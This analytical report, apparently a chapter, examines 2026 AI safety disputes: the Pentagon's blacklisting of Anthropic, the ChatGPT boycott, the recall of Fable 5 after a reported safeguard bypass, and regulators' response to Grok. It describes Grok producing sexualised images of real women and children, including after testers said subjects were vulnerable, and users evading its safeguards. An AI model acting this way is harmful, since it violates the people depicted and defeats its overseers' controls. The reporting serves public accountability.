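In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

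Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

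Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the agreement, but the ban on contractors was far more dangerous. Read literally, it applied to Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Its revenue instead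 more than doubled between the first and second quarters, but a judge had blocked the ban by then, so this growth doesn't show that the ban would have done little harm.

### The government's argument

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. Michael argued that an AI model is a "black box", and that Anthropic could disable it or change its behavior during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operations, had questioned the use of Claude in one of them, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

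Part of the government's position is reasonable. An elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and no commander wants to learn of a supplier's objections halfway through an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. A military planner could fairly consider that arrangement unworkable.

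But these are reasons to change suppliers, as Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar pointed out, and Anthropic had offered to help with that. The technical claims needed to justify going further were weak. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black-box model.

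The government also acted oddly for a customer that feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon was angry enough to punish Anthropic, but it depended on Claude too much to stop using it immediately. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

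### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. A federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first law. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the designation under the second.

| 2026 | Court | Decision |
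|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the government-wide ban and the first designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the second designation while it considers the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In her account, the limits had been in place for two years without anyone in the government calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first raised that possibility after the dispute became public. Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons its "risk level escalated". The government replied that an administration that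 wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought that officials who were ready to sign a contract in private had no real fear of sabotage and wanted to make a public example of the company first.

The government also undermined its own ultimatum by telling the court it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract. The district court noted that, by this reasoning, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, although Hegseth had told the company that it could.

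The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its September ruling depended on what counts as a supply chain risk. The law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The two judges in the D.C. Circuit majority held that the law before them required no bad motive, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more. They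 had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied in November that the case raises no question broad enough to need the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

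Anthropic has the better argument about the ruling's scope. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a supplier counts as a risk because it builds restrictions into its model and might add more, the Pentagon could apply the same label to almost any of these developers.

The Pentagon sanctioned Anthropic for keeping a safety commitment, which gives other developers a reason to promise less. A company that never limits military use avoids this risk, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that such companies were available.

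### How many people left ChatGPT

Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. A boycott campaign urged people to leave ChatGPT, and the market research firm Sensor Tower recorded a sharp reaction in the United States. The figures below, from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), compare Saturday 28 February with the day before.

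| US measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls | Up 295% | Not reported |
| Downloads | Down 13% | Up 51% |
| Daily users | Down 13% | Up 5% |
| One-star reviews in Apple's store | Up 775% | Not reported |
| Rank in Apple's store | 2nd | 1st |

The 295% figure is the increase in daily uninstalls of the ChatGPT app from Friday to Saturday. If 1,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, 3,950 would have deleted it on Saturday, and both numbers could be a tiny fraction of all users. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Lee gives percentages but not the number of people, so these figures don't show what share of ChatGPT's users left.

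The other declines are smaller than they look. ChatGPT's downloads had risen 14% on Friday, so Saturday's 13% fall only returned them to about Thursday's level:

1.14 × 0.87 ≈ 0.99

They fell again on Sunday, to about 6% below it. Daily use dropped by 17% between Friday and Sunday but was only 2% lower than in the previous week, so most of that drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Daily users worldwide rose 3% on Monday.

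Claude gained proportionally much more than ChatGPT lost. Its US downloads doubled in two days. It had ranked 124th in Apple's US store in late January, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose, by 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's. Even if Claude's audience had doubled and every new user had abandoned ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its audience.

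These figures stop on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they don't show how long the change lasted. Deleting the app also doesn't close an account, and people can quickly reinstall it or keep using the website. A boycott campaign's tally of supporters doesn't reliably measure how many people left either, because some may pledge to leave but stay, and others may leave without telling the campaign.

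OpenAI still reacted quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and promised to amend the contract to bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that he also called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision". By contrast, critics of Google's late safety report had campaigned for months without winning any public concession. The users who deleted ChatGPT may not be the only reason OpenAI responded, because some of its employees also sided with Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit. But a company that depends on new users has good reason to worry when they start choosing a rival, even if few existing users have left.

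### Why leaving was easy

People could follow this dispute without understanding a model card or a table in a safety framework, as earlier shortfalls had required. One company had refused the Pentagon and another had accepted within hours, so anyone who disapproved knew which app to delete and which to install.

Leaving ChatGPT was also easy. Claude was free to try and did most of what people used ChatGPT for. Anthropic had recently released a tool for importing a user's saved "memory", the personal details that a chatbot keeps between conversations, so people who switched didn't have to start again. Switching is harder for businesses, but Lee's figures cover only apps and websites.

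Many people also switched at once, and the app charts made this visible. A person who cancels a subscription alone achieves almost nothing and knows it. When a rival app jumps to first place, the same person can reasonably think that leaving will add to a larger effect, and news coverage of the ranking brings in others who had not heard of the dispute. In terms of Barnett's three steps, the episode made people more likely to notice, disapprove and act, all within one weekend. Some people may have switched out of curiosity, since downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9% at the same time.

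### Safety or politics

The boycott can be read as a response to a safety shortfall. Anthropic had given a technical reason for one of its limits, saying Claude was too unreliable to kill people without supervision. Someone who believed OpenAI had accepted looser terms could sensibly conclude that it was being less careful. Altman's promise to rule out domestic surveillance suggests critics had found a gap in the first version of the deal.

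Politics explains more of the pattern, though. OpenAI's critics objected to its new customer and the terms of the deal, and no one had shown that signing it broke an earlier safety commitment. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", so choosing a chatbot became a way to side with or against his administration. Claude's downloads had already risen 37% on Friday, when OpenAI's deal had been public for a few hours at most. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "applaudable that a company stood up to the government". That is a view about the power of the state, and it could apply to a company in any industry.

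Users also ignored safety news about both companies. Three days before the ban, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, but people still rushed to its app. Earlier in February, The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, but users did not leave in similar numbers. Switching to Claude was also not a way to avoid military AI, because the Pentagon was using Claude in a war.

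Many people probably had both motives, and analyzing the one-star reviews could help separate them. On present evidence, the boycott shows that users will leave an AI developer when the choice is simple and morally charged, but it is weak evidence that they would leave over a failed safeguard or a missing test.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

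Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

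Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes press reports that a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic later identified the researchers as Amazon's. Amazon profits from Anthropic's growth and had reason to keep the problem quiet, so the disclosure is a notable exception to partners' tolerance of safety shortfalls, whatever Amazon expected the government to do.

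Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It had warned at launch that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing models. Anthropic also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was fair, transparent and set out in law.

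By the definitions used earlier, this was a failed safeguard, though the failure was probably mild. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government published no evidence against it.

### Whether using a model is an export

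Lutnick relied on two parts of US export law. One lets the Commerce Department place temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Reuters reported that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason.

The fear was plausible, since a model that finds software flaws quickly would be useful to a foreign spy agency. The legal argument was much weaker. Export law covers sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable 5 users type requests and get answers, but they don't receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The Commerce Department had itself advised companies in 2009,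 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had that power.

The department's best reply concerns *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But ordinary software poses a similar problem, because programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order was also far broader than its stated reason required, because it applied to a Canadian accountant as much as to a Chinese intelligence officer.

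Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that some observers suspected the administration of continuing its feud with Anthropic, and notes that the government had not explained why it singled the company out. Officials were worried about more than one company, which is some evidence against this suspicion. On 26 June, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Still, that was a request, while the order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties.

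### What customers lost, and the terms of return

Anthropic's customers lost access to its best product but could still use its older models. They had done nothing wrong and had no say in the matter. One of them, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government rather than Anthropic on 23 June.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access the next day, but those using the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

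When Fable 5 returned, it was slightly worse for honest users. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported bypass in more than 99% of attempts, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model. Subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July. After that, they had to pay for it with extra credits.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a wide release. It said it would tell them quickly about serious bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers on a common way to rate how dangerous a bypass is. Some of this extended work that Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years, so not all of it resulted from the order. The promises are voluntary,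 like most of the safety commitments that developers have since weakened.

Anthropic has resisted the Pentagon since February, yet it settled with the Commerce Department in less than three weeks. The Pentagon could withdraw its own business and some of its contractors', while the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's best product away from all its customers. Fortune (2026) points out that an open fight could also have hindered the company's share offering. The departments' demands also differed, since the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon two limits it had publicly defended, and the Commerce Department wanted stronger safeguards and more testing, which Anthropic already said it believed in.

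## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators of several countries

The failure of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was far worse and much easier to see than the bypass that took Fable 5 offline. In January 2026, Grok edited real photographs to undress women and children at strangers' request, and posted the results on X, the social network xAI owned. Governments on several continents responded, some by blocking access, but the longest block lasted about three weeks. By early December, no regulator was known to have fined either company over the images.

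### How the images spread

Grok has a public account on X, where anyone can ask it to alter a picture. Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase. The women in them included actresses, influencers and ordinary users of X.

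A woman could not protect herself by leaving X, because anyone with her photograph could still upload it. The people using the feature were getting what they asked for and had no reason to leave. X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement had just reached the highest level in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and they may not explain the record, but such high engagement makes a mass departure in protest unlikely.

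### How many images there were

Three organisations measured the scale of Grok's sexualised image generation. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, published the first figures on 5 January in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of images and used the result to estimate the total.

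| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | About 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |

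The figure for children rests on 101 images that the Center found in its sample. Its estimates imply that Grok made about 4.6 million images in those 11 days, so the calculation is:

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

The figure of 23,000 such images is an estimate from a sample. Sampling error means that the true number could easily lie between 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could widen that range. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, is therefore wrong to treat 23,000 as a minimum. AI Forensics' 2% is higher than the Center's 0.5% because it includes every image of a young-looking person, sexualised or not.

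The total of 3 million may also overstate the abuse, because the Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish who had consented. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk apparently did. But even a small fraction of 3 million would be a very large number of victims. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

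### X's restrictions and its defense

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still use the account to undress people in images. On 14 January X announced that the account would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing for any user. It also promised to block users from generating such images through any part of Grok on X, but only in countries or regions where the images were illegal. xAI was preparing a similar block for the separate Grok app.

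The measures made sexualised images less common on X. AI Forensics' update, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of this fall must have come before or just as X introduced the second set of restrictions. On Grok's own website and app, however, users could still make much more explicit images, including full nudity. X was also slow to remove images already posted. Holyrood reports that 29 of the Center's 101 images of children were still public on 15 January.

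X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It also said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot. Users share the blame, since they chose the photographs and wrote the requests. But X's argument fits a photo-editing program better than a chatbot that can refuse a request, and Grok published these images from its own account. Musk also said that Britain wanted an excuse for censorship, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

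### Three short blocks

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. Blocking was the fastest sanction available, and all three governments soon lifted their blocks.

| Authority | Action | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | 10 January | Lifted conditionally on 1 February, after 22 days |
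| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | 11 January | Lifted on 23 January, after 12 days |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok | 16 January | Lifted on 21 January, after 5 days |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X | 12 January | Open, with no provisional decision announced |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X | 26 January | Open, with no decision |
| 35 US state attorneys general | Wrote to xAI asking for assurances | Early 2026 | Outcome unclear |
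| California's attorney general | Ordered X and Grok to stop producing the images | Early 2026 | Outcome unclear |

The Philippines accepted the broadest promise. Its cybercrime center said that the Grok app would no longer use "any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). The government also cited a technical assessment by several agencies (Darang, *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*, 2026).

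Malaysia's communications regulator met representatives of X on 21 January and restored access to Grok two days later. It relied on "explanations and initial assurances", according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026), and said it would continue to monitor the app. The Sun Malaysia reports that the regulator, which had earlier appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings, did not specify what X had changed.

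Indonesia kept its block on Grok the longest. It restored access after X sent the government a letter committing to strengthen its safeguards, restrict some features and prepare for future incidents. An official quoted in Werner (2026), *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance*, called the letter "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervisory process". The ministry said it would keep testing Grok and could block it again.

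Governments had reasonable grounds for lifting the blocks early. A block also shuts out people who use Grok for homework or programming, and a government that never lifts one gives the company no reason to improve. X had also made real changes by then. But the Malaysian public could not tell whether their regulator had checked those changes or relied on X's account of them.

### What Reuters found after the restrictions

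Nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They invented stories in which the subject had not consented. One reporter asked for a shy colleague in a bikini, then added that the colleague had been abused as a child. Grok produced the images anyway, and continued after the reporter wrote that the man was crying.

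| Reuters' tests | 14 to 16 January | 27 to 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so xAI can hardly argue that the problem was too hard to solve.

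The lower rate in the second round is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed and each prompt were an independent test, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. Grok also did not reliably identify the requests as inappropriate. It produced no sexualised image for 24 of the 98 prompts, but explained only seven times that the request was inappropriate. In other cases it gave a generic error, did not respond, or produced an image of somebody else.

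These tests don't prove that X broke its promise of 14 January. The firmest part of the promise covered Grok's public account, which had largely stopped producing the images. The reporters used the chatbot privately, where the promise applied only to illegal images. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which US law treats more severely, and Britain did not make it a crime to create such intimate images until 6 February. X had worded its promise so narrowly that Grok could produce humiliating images in private use without clearly breaching it.

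The results are harder to reconcile with Ofcom's later statement, in its October update, that xAI had also restricted the separate Grok service early in the year to stop people from making or viewing images of real people in bikinis and similar clothing. At least one of the successful testers was in London. Either those restrictions came after the test or Grok did not apply them reliably.

In April, NBC News found dozens of sexualised images of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month, according to NewsX, which also reported that users had found ways around the safeguards. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that xAI was still hosting explicit images and videos of celebrities and at least one politician. xAI removed the items WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes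 of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. None of the three Asian governments is known to have blocked Grok again.

A regulator could get better proof by writing a fixed set of prompts, running them on every version of Grok before and after the repair, and publishing the failure rates. Ofcom has done something similar for terrorist and hate content on X. In May 2026 X committed to review reports of suspected content of this kind within an average of 24 hours, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X sends Ofcom figures every quarter, which Ofcom compares with its own tests. X met its targets in the first quarter, but Ofcom still doubts that it is taking down enough illegal content. A company can review reports quickly and still make bad decisions, so a test of Grok would have to assess the images themselves.

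### The investigations in Britain and Brussels

Ofcom moved quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and opening its investigation a week later. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had already said she would support the regulator if it decided to block X in Britain, according to Geo News' *Ofcom launches probe into Musk's X over 'deeply concerning' deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

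By 14 October, Ofcom had issued no provisional decision, so the question that prompted its investigation of X remained unanswered. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had also been examining whether X kept children away from pornography, and discovered that some accounts could see age-restricted material without proving their age. X fixed this, which made the site safer for children, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding, though it may return to it. Ofcom acknowledges that the flaw had no direct connection with the Grok images.

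On 5 January a European Commission spokesman told reporters that Grok's output was "illegal", "appalling" and "disgusting", rather than "spicy" (Fortune, 2026). The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, it had not reached a decision by 3 December.

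Separately, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, before most of the sexualised images appeared, for deceptive design, a lack of transparency about advertising and poor access to data for researchers, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA in July 2026. The plan probably addresses those older violations, because the Commission has made no finding on Grok.

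Other governments chose milder measures. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Australia asked X for information, Canada widened a privacy investigation and Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images. India warned X, which blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts. Indian officials were reportedly dissatisfied because X had removed the content without addressing the policies that allowed it.

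In the US, the letter from 35 state attorneys general and California's cease-and-desist order warned xAI, according to Dagens. Neither in itself cost the company any money. The cease-and-desist order is the stronger warning, because ignoring it would give California better evidence in a later lawsuit.

### Why there was still no ruling

A sexual image of a child is illegal to possess in Britain even if a computer made it. Many of the other images were harder to classify, because the law on generated images of real adults in bikinis varies from country to country. Even a clearly illegal image does not prove that X broke the DSA or Britain's Online Safety Act, because both laws mainly concern the company's systems. A regulator has to show that X assessed the risks badly, took too few precautions or responded too slowly, and X holds most of the evidence.

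X had published three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform a "low risk item". X seems to have treated Grok as outside the scope of the reports. Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The argument is persuasive because Grok answers inside posts on X, but the Commission has to establish the point firmly enough to survive an appeal.

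A missing assessment could eventually make X's position worse, because X would have to explain why it left out a chatbot with an account on its own platform. A company that had assessed the danger and misjudged it could at least show its reasoning. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from The Washington Post, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

Outsiders had trouble filling this gap. Marsh, the head of tech research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research on such images. Musk had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed that case, and an appeal was pending in January. Researchers could still document these images because Grok posted so many of them publicly, but they cannot sample what people make privately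 in the app.

Responsibility was also split between regulators. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could investigate images people shared on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service. Britain's act covers chatbots only if they let users share content with each other, search the internet or produce pornography. The country's data protection regulator opened its own investigation of X and xAI. Abroad, each authority applied a different law. Jahangir notes that an international network of online safety regulators exists but has no enforcement powers, and national rules limit what its members can tell one another.

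The British and European procedures are deliberately slow. Ofcom must gather evidence, publish a provisional view and let X reply before it makes a decision. To block X, it would have to persuade a court that blocking was proportionate, and it says it would rarely ask because of the effect on free expression. These protections are worth having when a regulator can shut down a network that millions of people use to argue about politics. Indonesia and Malaysia acted within days but gave up most of their leverage within weeks, whereas Ofcom and the Commission can still impose a large fine.

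American pressure may have slowed the European case further. Vergnolle writes that the US administration is pushing hard for European regulators to ease enforcement of the DSA, but the delay alone does not prove that this had an effect. The Commission opened DSA proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and was still issuing preliminary findings against it in late 2026, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. By that standard, ten months without a decision on Grok is normal. The Meta findings also suggest that American pressure has not entirely stopped the Commission from pursuing American companies. A better test of its influence will be whether any fine matches the seriousness of the harm.

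### The partners who stayed

Apple and Google could have removed Grok or X from their app stores without waiting for a regulator, and campaigners urged them to in January. Neither company is known to have removed either app, and in October Ofcom was still describing new restrictions on the Grok app in Britain. Removal would have hurt xAI badly because it would have affected many countries at once. Removing X would also have meant dropping a major social network over one feature, which is a serious decision for a private company to make. Apple and Google could have demanded that X turn off image editing until it had fixed the problem, but if they did, it was in private.

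Advertisers, the cloud companies that host or resell xAI's models, and the US agencies that bought Grok also had leverage. None is known to have left publicly over the images, though some may have complained in private or quietly spent less. The scandal was evidence of how little xAI had invested in safety, as well as a fault in one product. An agency that uses Grok to summarise documents might overlook this and reason that the image feature has nothing to do with its work.

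The federal government used export powers in its order against Anthropic's Fable 5, but it is not known to have issued a similar order against Grok. Those powers do not concern sexual images, but the difference is still striking because Grok's images had already harmed identifiable people, while the danger from Fable 5 was mostly hypothetical.

None of xAI's backers replied when reporters asked about the images, according to a timeline in Futurism (2026). By June xAI belonged to SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public in one of the largest offerings ever. WIRED published its findings that week. Anyone investing in SpaceX for its rockets and satellites would also be investing in Grok, so demand for the shares would be very weak evidence of what investors thought of the chatbot.

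The images were public and heads of government had condemned them, so ignorance cannot explain this silence. Part of the reason may be that companies that advertise on X or sell computing power to xAI would lose business by leaving. Partners may also have expected little of xAI, which had never marketed itself as the cautious developer and later received an F in the Future of Life Institute's index.

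### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Diario Libre's *Entra en vigor la prohibición de la UE contra los "deepfakes" sexualizados* (2026) reports that the ban, which followed the outrage over Grok, took effect under the AI Act on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says that nobody may sell, supply or use such systems in the EU. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

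The ban partly closes the legal gap that slowed the Grok case. It applies to the tool itself, so an authority need not first prove that a large platform mishandled its risks. It also covers small websites that fall outside the DSA's rules for very large platforms. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, so they can act when a regulator hesitates.

The ban's effect on Grok is less certain. The ban is easy to apply to a website that exists to undress people in images, but Grok is a general chatbot that produces banned images only when its safeguards fail. Someone will have to decide how often they must fail before the ban applies. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

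On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks. The requests, made under the Digital Services Act, can lead to investigations and fines but do not imply that any of the companies broke the law. They also put some of the burden on the partners, which had been able to stay quiet about Grok.

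Enforcement against the tools themselves had barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes research for Green members of the European Parliament that found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online in the EU that afternoon. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

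One day is too short to judge a law, and one of the ten sites appeared to have closed. But national offices that are still new will have to do much of the work. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old, and it should play a leading part because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had enforced the ones it had. The ban covers tools that the older rules missed, but the Commission's unfinished case matters more for X, because X's duties under the DSA were already in force when Grok began posting the images.

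## Character.AI, ChatGPT and harm to young and distressed users

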